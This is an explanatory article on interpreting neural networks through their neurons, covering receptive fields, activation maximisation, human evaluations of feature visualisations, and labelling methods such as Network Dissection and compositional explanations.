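# Explaining neural networks by their neurons and features: what activations show in image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

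## What does it mean to explain a network by its neurons?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. It does this by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. People choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. There are often millions of weights, and people cannot tell from reading them why the network gave a particular answer.

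One way to explain a network is by its neurons. Researchers run many inputs through a trained network, record the activity of single neurons, and try to establish what property of the input a neuron responds to (a feature) and whether the output depends on it. They first studied image classifiers and later agents, which are programs that choose actions in a game or other environment. Much current research on the insides of language models grew out of this work, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

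### From pixels to activation maps

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. In many image networks the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For a grey image, a 5 by 5 filter needs 25 weights however large the image is, whereas a neuron connected to every pixel would need 10,000 weights for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. After the ReLU, the sums form an activation map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A filter and its map together make up a channel, and a layer has many channels. The last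 convolutional layer of VGG-16, a heavily studied classifier, has 512. Because a filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single neuron and call it a "unit".

For example, one such filter is 3 by 3, with the weights −1, 0, +1 in every row and a bias of zero. Its input pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Patch | Each row of pixels | Weighted sum over three rows | After ReLU |
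|---|---|---|---|
| Dark left, bright right | 0, 0, 1 | 3 × (0 + 0 + 1) = 3 | 3 |
| Bright left, dark right | 1, 0, 0 | 3 × (−1 + 0 + 0) = −3 | 0 |

So the filter responds to a vertical edge only if it goes from dark to bright. After the ReLU, a reversed edge gives zero. A blank white patch also gives zero, because the −1 and the +1 cancel, so this channel no longer distinguishes the two. We learn a good deal about the patch from an activation of 3 but hardly anything from an activation of 0, which is one reason researchers mostly ask what increases a neuron's activation.

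Filters in the second layer slide over the first layer's activation maps and take in all of its channels. A second-layer filter with positive weights on a vertical-edge map and a horizontal-edge map can respond to corners, and later layers can combine corners and curves into more complex patterns. Each step also widens the receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence a given activation. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the exact width. It is 1 plus a term for each layer, which is the filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers (the stride is how many positions the filter moves at each step). Three 3 by 3 layers at stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the width grows to 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

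That width is an upper limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a pixel's influence on a neuron falls off in a bell curve from the centre of the receptive field, and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. A crop of a deep neuron's full theoretical field therefore probably includes many pixels that had little or no effect on its activation.

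### Classifiers and agents

Image classifiers are usually trained by supervised learning on labeled examples, such as photographs that people have marked "ski resort" or "kitchen". The network produces a score for every class, and the training procedure measures how far the scores are from the correct label and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The labels specify only the correct class, not what the hidden layers (those between input and output) should detect. If a neuron in a hidden layer comes to respond to snow, it does so because that helped reduce the error.

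In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy. Its value function estimates the total future reward from a given situation, usually discounting later rewards. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17 steps, and faster routes score higher. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

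Many of the agents whose networks researchers have examined were trained with one of two algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, using it to train a convolutional network on seven Atari games from raw pixels. DQN is a value-based method. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and training moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the action probabilities directly. *Vejde* (2025), which trains its agents with PPO, explains that the algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO normally trains a "critic" that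 estimates value alongside the "actor" that picks actions.

A hidden neuron's possible roles depend on what the network outputs. In a DQN agent, all hidden neurons feed into estimates of future reward. In a PPO agent whose actor and critic share their early layers, a neuron in those layers may matter to the choice of action, the value estimate, or both, so an experimenter who watches only one output can miss its role.

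Agents are also harder to explain than classifiers because they are trained without labels. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) notes that a reward evaluates a decision without indicating whether it was the correct one. A researcher can sort a classifier's inputs by their true class and see which class a neuron favours, but an agent's inputs often have no right answer to sort by.

An agent also makes decisions in sequence. A lost life in an Atari game may result from a move made fifty frames earlier, so an accurate explanation of the last action may not explain the loss. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so some agents carry a memory from step to step, and others receive several recent frames stacked together. A neuron in such an agent may respond to movement or to an earlier event, and a still picture will not reveal what it responds to.

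The agent's behaviour also determines its inputs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a difficulty for training, because successive states are highly correlated and the data shift as the agent learns new behaviour. It makes interpretation harder too, because a researcher who collects the frames on which a neuron is most active will see only places the agent went. A neuron that never activates may be useless, or it may respond to a danger the agent has learned to avoid.

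### Explaining after training, and what to ask

All of this is post-hoc explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) define post-hoc techniques as those applied after training to otherwise opaque systems. The alternative is to design the network so that people can understand it. For example, a concept bottleneck model might first score a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from those scores alone.

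Barez and colleagues give two reasons for caution about building networks that way. Accuracy drops when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs, and the makers of a model restricted to listed concepts cannot use it to discover concepts they had not thought of. Post-hoc methods can reveal such concepts and work on networks that already exist, but a readable account of those networks may not exist.

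Post-hoc methods also differ in the question they answer. A saliency map marks the pixels to which an output is most sensitive, typically by computing how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed a little. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write that these maps show *where* a network looks, while their own study of neurons aims to find out *what* it is looking for.

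A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, and sometimes that is enough. One image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to accompany the horse pictures, and a map that highlights the tag exposes the problem. But if the map highlights the horse's head, the network may be responding to the shape of the ears, the texture of the coat, or a bridle, and the map looks much the same in each case. Saliency maps can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some turned out to be insensitive to the network's own parameters, which is a serious fault in a method meant to explain the network.

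### From cats to classifiers

The idea of studying a single cell by finding what it responds to comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from individual cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that many responded to edges of a particular orientation within a small region of the visual field. That region is called the cell's receptive field, and the term was later adopted in computing. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the layers of his 1980 neocognitron, a forerunner of the convolutional network, on the cell types that Hubel and Wiesel had described.

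For a long time researchers could easily inspect only the first layer of an artificial network, whose weights apply to pixels and can be printed as a picture. The weights of a deeper layer apply to other neurons' activations, so printing them shows nothing recognisable. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues looked for ways to visualise deeper layers in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. An existing shortcut added up the first-layer filters most strongly connected to a second-layer neuron. It had revealed corner detectors, but it ignored the nonlinear functions between the layers. Erhan and colleagues instead searched for the input that makes a chosen neuron respond most, which they called activation maximisation. They concluded that interpretation was possible "at the unit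 level", a result they found counter-intuitive.

Work on convolutional classifiers followed soon after. In work that first appeared in 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. They traced activations back towards the pixels using a deconvolutional network, which approximately reconstructs a layer's input from its output. Early layers responded to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Also in 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied saliency maps to such classifiers, so the "what" and "where" approaches have developed in parallel.

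### Three claims about a neuron

Suppose a channel activates most strongly on pictures containing trees. Bau and colleagues ask whether such a match is a spurious correlation or whether the channel has a causal role in how the network handles trees. There is also a possibility between these two, so it helps to distinguish three claims: the channel *responds to* trees, it *represents* trees, and the network *uses* it because of trees.

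To say that a neuron responds to X is to claim that its activation depends statistically on whether X is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, treats carrying information as the least restrictive notion of representation, under which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Too many such claims are true of the same neuron. The edge-sensitive cells of the visual cortex respond to an edge in the image, to the boundary between two objects and to a bit of texture, and the recordings alone give no reason to prefer one description over the others. Similarly, the tree channel might respond to leaves, to green things with a fine texture, or to outdoor scenes.

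Saying that a neuron represents something, rather than just indicates it, usually implies that the neuron's response can be wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) observe in *What does it mean to represent?* that smoke indicates fire but does not represent it in any meaningful way. By contrast, when a frog's fly-detecting neuron responds to black dots on a screen, the standard account is that it has misrepresented the dots as flies, because evolution selected it for detecting flies.

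An activation can be called a mistake only relative to a task. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electric outlets. If the relevant brain area responded to outlets just as it does to faces, one could call it a flawless detector of "faces or outlets". Its response to an outlet is a mistake if its task is, for example, to identify other people. A classifier has a known task, but nobody specified tasks for its hidden neurons, so a researcher who calls a neuron's activation a mistake has already assumed what the neuron is for.

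Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be capable of being wrong. Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and it could in principle get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not require the last condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it and shows that when part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, calling this a misrepresentation helps explain why the network then gives the wrong label. That seems a good reason to use the stricter sense when explaining errors. Machine-learning papers often use the looser sense, though, so a reader who sees "this neuron represents trees" should check whether the evidence shows more than that the neuron responds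 to trees.

The claim that a network uses the information its neurons carry is causal, so recording activations cannot establish it. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects. A simple linear decoder could read an object's pose from its middle layers, but this does not show that the network's answers depend on pose. Testing that requires an intervention. In the brain, electrical stimulation of the face area produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. In an artificial network, the simplest counterpart is ablation, which means setting a neuron to zero and measuring what the network can no longer do.

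Even a successful intervention may not show that a network behaved as it did because of X. If the tree channel also responds to striped shirts, for example, ablating it might lower accuracy only on images with shirts. Barez and colleagues therefore set three conditions for saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue": its activation is large whenever the concept is present, its activation is near zero otherwise, and manipulating it shifts the output towards or away from blue. Many neurons also activate when the concept is absent, which is why part of the field has moved from studying single neurons to studying directions across several of them.

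Biologists established decades ago that the frog's optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey, but they still debate exactly what it represents.

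## How can one see what a neuron responds to?

Researchers find out what a neuron responds to by looking at inputs that activate it strongly. They search a dataset for such inputs or construct new ones.

### Searching a dataset

The search requires only a trained network and a large set of images. The researcher runs every image through the network, saves the activation map of the channel under study, and records the map's highest value and its position. The researcher then sorts the images by that value and crops each of the top-activating examples to the receptive field of its peak position. If the strides up to that layer multiply to 16, moving one position on the map shifts the receptive field by 16 pixels in the image, so the peak's position determines which patch to crop. If the top nine patches all contain wheels, the channel probably responds to something about wheels.

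Some studies rank images by the average of the map instead of its peak. This favours images in which the pattern fills the frame over images with a single strong instance, which would rank high by peak.

The patches are real and easy to collect, but Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs*, notes that they sometimes hint at what a neuron responds to without making their common feature easy to identify. Photographs also include whatever usually accompanies the feature. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so one cannot tell from nine pictures of dogs whether the neuron needs the eyes or the face.

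### Constructing an image

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, is supposed to separate the two. It keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step of the search, without the penalty, as x ← x + η ∂a/∂x. The program computes how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. The researcher chooses the step size η and when to stop. The search finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest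 one.

The edge filter from the previous section, with weights −1, 0, +1 in every row, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose each row of the starting patch is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6. The activation is 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. While the sum is positive, the derivative for each pixel is its weight, so a step of size 0.1 darkens the left column by 0.1 and brightens the right column by 0.1. After four steps each row is 0, 0.5, 1 and the activation is 3, the most this filter can produce. The middle column does not change because it has no effect on the neuron. If each row had started as 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, the ReLU's output and the gradient would both have been zero, and the patch would not have changed.

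In real visualisations, regions that do not affect the neuron keep the noise they started with, just as the middle column stayed unchanged. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) fades out the regions that received little gradient during the search.

The plain search fails for a deep neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article behind the most widely used version of the method, reports that it produces images full of "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", in which brightness jumps from pixel to pixel. Photographs are mostly smooth, but the bare objective does not reward smoothness. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to adjust, and many changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large activation. Adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels them, seem to rely on the same sensitivity. The network's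 layout also contributes, because layers with a stride above one and pooling layers, which shrink a map by merging neighbouring values, leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that each step adds to the image. According to the article, nobody fully understands the noise.

Researchers use several regularisers to reduce this noise. A frequency penalty lowers the image's score for differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods weaken real edges along with the noise. Jitter means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid stops working when it moves by two pixels, but a wheel remains recognisable.

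A learned image prior constrains the search more strongly. The researcher trains a generative model on real images and searches only among the images it can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. If a neuron responds only to a beak, the generative model will probably add the rest of the bird.

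The program can also search in different coordinates. It describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescales them so that broad shapes are as easy to change as fine detail. This does not change which images are maxima, but it tends to change which one the search reaches. A 2023 method called MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of photographs and adjusts only where its crests fall. MACO was still in use in 2025 and 2026.

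A single visualisation can mislead even when it looks clean. *Feature Visualization* shows an image generated for one GoogLeNet channel, with eyes and downward curves that suggested the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the program generated several images at once, with a reward for making them differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The channel responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it most included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

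VITAL, a recent method from Görgün and colleagues, is meant to keep the images realistic without hand-made penalties. They take real images that activate the neuron strongly, record how activations in several layers are distributed over them, and adjust the artificial image to give it a similar distribution rather than to maximise the neuron's activation. A pattern repeated across the whole picture would produce too many high values, so this objective discourages it. They also made an image for each output class and fed it back to the same network. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 21 per cent of the images from the wave-based method, 29 per cent of those from MACO, and 99.9 per cent of those from VITAL. The first two figures are surprisingly low for images optimised to raise the score of the intended class. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images were also easier to name. But the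 method takes its target from real examples, so it probably inherits some of their misleading correlations, though they try to limit this by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single image that most activates a feature with a distribution of images, q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and a(x) is the feature's activation. With β = 0 this gives ordinary photographs, and a larger β favours images that activate the feature more. They prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. To draw samples, they estimate p(x) with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As with other learned priors, the generator may add details that are not needed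 to activate the feature.

### Do the images help people predict a neuron?

For more than ten years after 2009, people judged these images mainly by looking at them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well such images help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference images that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with natural ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the natural images. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people,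 and participants did not do significantly better on channels picked by hand for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

So the synthetic images were informative, but less so than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. A defender could reply that synthetic images are meant to isolate what causes a neuron to respond, and that the test didn't measure this because a person can match photographs using whatever usually accompanies the cause.

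Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered in a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more, which requires knowing which part of the image matters. There were five conditions, each with fifty crowd workers. Those who saw no reference images scored 60 per cent, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering sky. Those who saw synthetic images scored 67 per cent, and those who saw photographs or other kinds of reference scored 66 to 67 per cent. If synthetic images isolate causes better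 than photographs do, that did not help participants in this task.

Both studies used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the two-photograph test on nine networks, covering 767 units and collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. Scores with photographs as references were around 80 per cent for all nine networks, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images again gave lower scores than photographs. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since researchers had developed the visualisation method mostly on GoogLeNet, and it also worked poorly on agents trained on the platform game CoinRun.

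Tests with people are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. Their program measures how similar each of the two new photographs is to the strongly and weakly activating references, and converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks. The scores correlated with human results at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limits the correlation to about 0.82. For better evidence than a correlation with old data, they also picked units with very high and very low scores that nobody had yet tested, and 236 new participants did well on the first group and badly on the second. Across 835 networks, more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores.

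A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) revealed a flaw in the two-photograph test. The experiment replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should be almost no help to participants. They still scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the photographs. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on the transformer. Measured from these control scores, the transformer comes out ahead, by about 27 points to 23.

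This undermines the small differences between networks in the 2023 ranking, and probably some of those in the automated ranking, which also uses weakly activating references. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images looks safer. Borowski and colleagues included a condition with one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones to help rule out an answer, and photographs still did better, with 73 per cent against 65 for synthetic images.

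Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two open tasks. Participants studied a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active, then either clicked where they expected it in a new photograph or described it in words. The features were directions across several neurons, which avoids some of the problems with polysemantic neurons. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from a standard supervised transformer scored 86, and those from four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident about the features from DINOv2, which scored lowest.

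It is still unclear whether more capable networks are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between interpretability and accuracy, but with only six models they could have detected only a very strong one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were less interpretable, the opposite of the trend across the 835 networks. It used computed measures of clarity, which it checked against user studies. The answer seems to depend on how one measures interpretability.

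### Can a visualisation be trusted?

A neuron's visualisation need not show what the neuron responds to in photographs, although all these experiments assume some connection between the two. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to a trained GoogLeNet. The circuit makes a unit respond to one thing in photographs while its visualisation shows another.

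Say F is the original unit for the class "feather" and D a unit that responds to donuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. This is an easy distinction, because activation maximisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. With a large constant k, the new unit A can be written as

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

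For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

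A second trick needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a channel far more than any photograph does. In one ResNet-50 layer, Geirhos and colleagues added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the maximum for natural images. All 512 channels in the layer then gave nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an inspector, so Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators not to rely on visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

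Ordinary networks have no added circuit, but they do have the gap between photographs and synthetic images that makes the second trick work. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this gap already makes visualisations misleading in an unmodified GoogLeNet, using units in the last layer, where the correct class is known. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored near 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for photographs of cats. Similarity rose only in the last third.

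Differences in the earliest layers are little cause for concern, because a synthetic image can have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, since researchers describe many of their channels as detecting parts of objects. However, the check covered only one visualisation method and only the output classes. A channel in an early layer has few layers before it in which the network could process the two kinds of image differently, so its visualisation may well be more reliable.

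Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation could guarantee in principle. Suppose two neurons each receive the same two pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One computes 0.9 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, and the other has the weights swapped. Both reach their maximum when both pixels are white and their minimum when both are black, so their visualisations are identical, but if only the first pixel is white, one neuron gives 0.9 and the other 0.1.

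Their theorem extends this to neural networks. Suppose someone knows which inputs maximise and minimise a neuron's activation, and what the activations are at those inputs. If they always guess the midpoint for a new input, they will be off by at most half the range. No method of predicting activations from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, even for trained networks, because there is always another network with the same extremes on which the prediction is off by at least that much. No method can even guarantee to tell correctly whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Accurate prediction can be guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

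This is a worst-case result. The networks people train may be regular enough that a neuron's extreme activations are usually informative, and the 82 per cent in Borowski and colleagues' experiment suggests that they often are. For an ordinary network, it seems right to do as Geirhos and colleagues advise and use visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. If a channel's visualisation looks like feathers, the next step is to run photographs of feathers, fur and grass through the network and compare the activations.

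### The rest of a neuron's range

Top-activating examples are inputs of the kind the network normally handles, but they too show only an extreme of the neuron's response. The top nine of 50,000 images are 0.018 per cent of the set, and the activation is lower, often much lower, on nearly all the others.

In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people's understanding of a unit carries over to less extreme activations. They repeated the test on two networks, keeping the same extreme reference images but using less extreme photographs as the choices. When the choices came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, accuracy dropped steeply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to judge with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones. The activations formed a single smooth distribution,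 with no separate peak at the high end to suggest that the extreme images were a special case.

A neuron may respond to different things at different levels of activation. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that suppressing a neuron only within the activation range tied to one concept affected other concepts less than switching the neuron off.

The choice of threshold also matters. Zhou and colleagues show that when a feature is rare, the images above a fixed threshold tend to cluster just over it, so a slightly different threshold can replace many of them and change what the feature seems to mean.

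People who check a description only against the top examples can also miss that it is too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all nine patches, even though cats and horses don't activate the neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a description with a neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Having people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, so the researchers estimate the match from a carefully chosen sample.

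A researcher who has already sorted the dataset by activation can also look at images from several levels below the top, a simpler check that takes almost no extra work. If the top patches for a supposed dog-fur channel show terriers but those at the 90th percentile show carpets, the label needs to change.

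## How are neurons given labels, and how can one tell whether a label is right?

A person needs several minutes to look through patches and choose a word for each unit, and a large network has thousands of units. So researchers have automated the labelling, first with fixed lists of concepts and later with language models. They then needed ways to tell good labels from bad ones, which proved more difficult than expected.

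### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treat every convolutional unit as if it outlined one kind of thing in an image, and identify that kind by comparing the unit's activation maps with outlines that people have drawn. They merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, and renamed the labels so that each concept corresponds to an English word. Broden has 1,197 concepts, according to the longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

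The program runs all of Broden's images through the network and saves the unit's activation maps. It then sets a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Maps in deep layers are much coarser than the image (14 by 14 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in the last layers of VGG-16), so the program enlarges each map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values. It marks the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold and measures how well they match each concept:

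IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels marked for unit k in image x, and L_c(x) is the set of pixels in x labelled with concept c. IoU stands for intersection over union. The sums run over every image in the dataset except those with no labels of the concept's category.

Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, 300 pixels have the label "water", and 100 pixels are in both. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues do not derive this cut-off, but they report that changing it affects how many units count as detectors, not which networks have more of them.

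They also asked people to check the labels of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches for each unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The gap is partly due to the program's limited vocabulary. For example, it chose "crosswalk" for a unit that people had described as responding to horizontal lines. A unit that responds to something not in Broden scores badly, however clear its meaning is.

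In their 2020 version of the method, Bau and colleagues replaced the human outlines with a segmentation model, a network trained to label every pixel of an image. The model can detect 1,825 concepts in new photographs, so the method no longer needs a hand-labelled dataset. But the model makes mistakes, and its average IoU for objects is only 23.4 per cent. Bau and colleagues also raised the share of activations that count as high from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

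### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

A single-word label is often too narrow or too broad. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit in a ResNet-18 scene classifier for which the closest single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula found with up to ten concepts included pitches, tennis courts, badminton courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. So the unit responds to sports grounds in general.

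Another unit in the same network has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The example above, extended with more made-up numbers, shows how each term can help. "Water" alone has an IoU of 0.25. Suppose another 120 pixels are labeled "river" and the unit is active on 60 of them. "Water OR river" then covers 420 pixels, and the unit is active on 160 of them, so the IoU is 160/460, or 0.35. If 150 of the 420 pixels are blue and the unit is active on only 10 of those, adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 270 pixels, with the unit active on 150. The IoU rises to 150/320, or 0.47.

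Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach a new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), which gives about 12 billion formulas of length three. That is far too many to try, so they used beam search. The program scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best of the new formulas, and repeats this up to the maximum length. The search is fast, but it can miss the best formula because it never tries a pair of concepts that fit well together if neither is among the ten best alone.

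For years it was unclear how often beam search misses the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) give the first algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, provided that formulas grow one concept at a time and do not repeat a concept. The algorithm estimates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula if that estimate is lower than a score already found. When concepts overlap, as "cat" and "leg" do, 10 to 40 per cent of the labels from beam search were not the best available.

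Over all 512 units in the layer that Mu and Andreas studied, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase comes from having more formulas to choose from, since the best score cannot fall when the list gets longer. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

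Someone has to look at the images as well as the formula to tell which group a unit belongs to. For example, the images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, but the formula looks like a list of unrelated things because Broden has no label for vertical rails.

Later work has removed some limits of the method. *Network Dissection* and Mu and Andreas label only a unit's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations into ranges and finds a separate formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a segmentation model that accepts any text description, so a researcher who suspects that "vertical rails" is missing from the list of concepts can add it.

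### Labels in free text

Other methods don't need outlines. MILAN (2022) trained a small captioning network on descriptions written by people, then used it to describe the images that most activate a neuron. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to compare a neuron's most activating images with a long list of words and choose the best match. A word list may not contain the right concept, however, and captions of a few images tend to be too specific. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix both problems.

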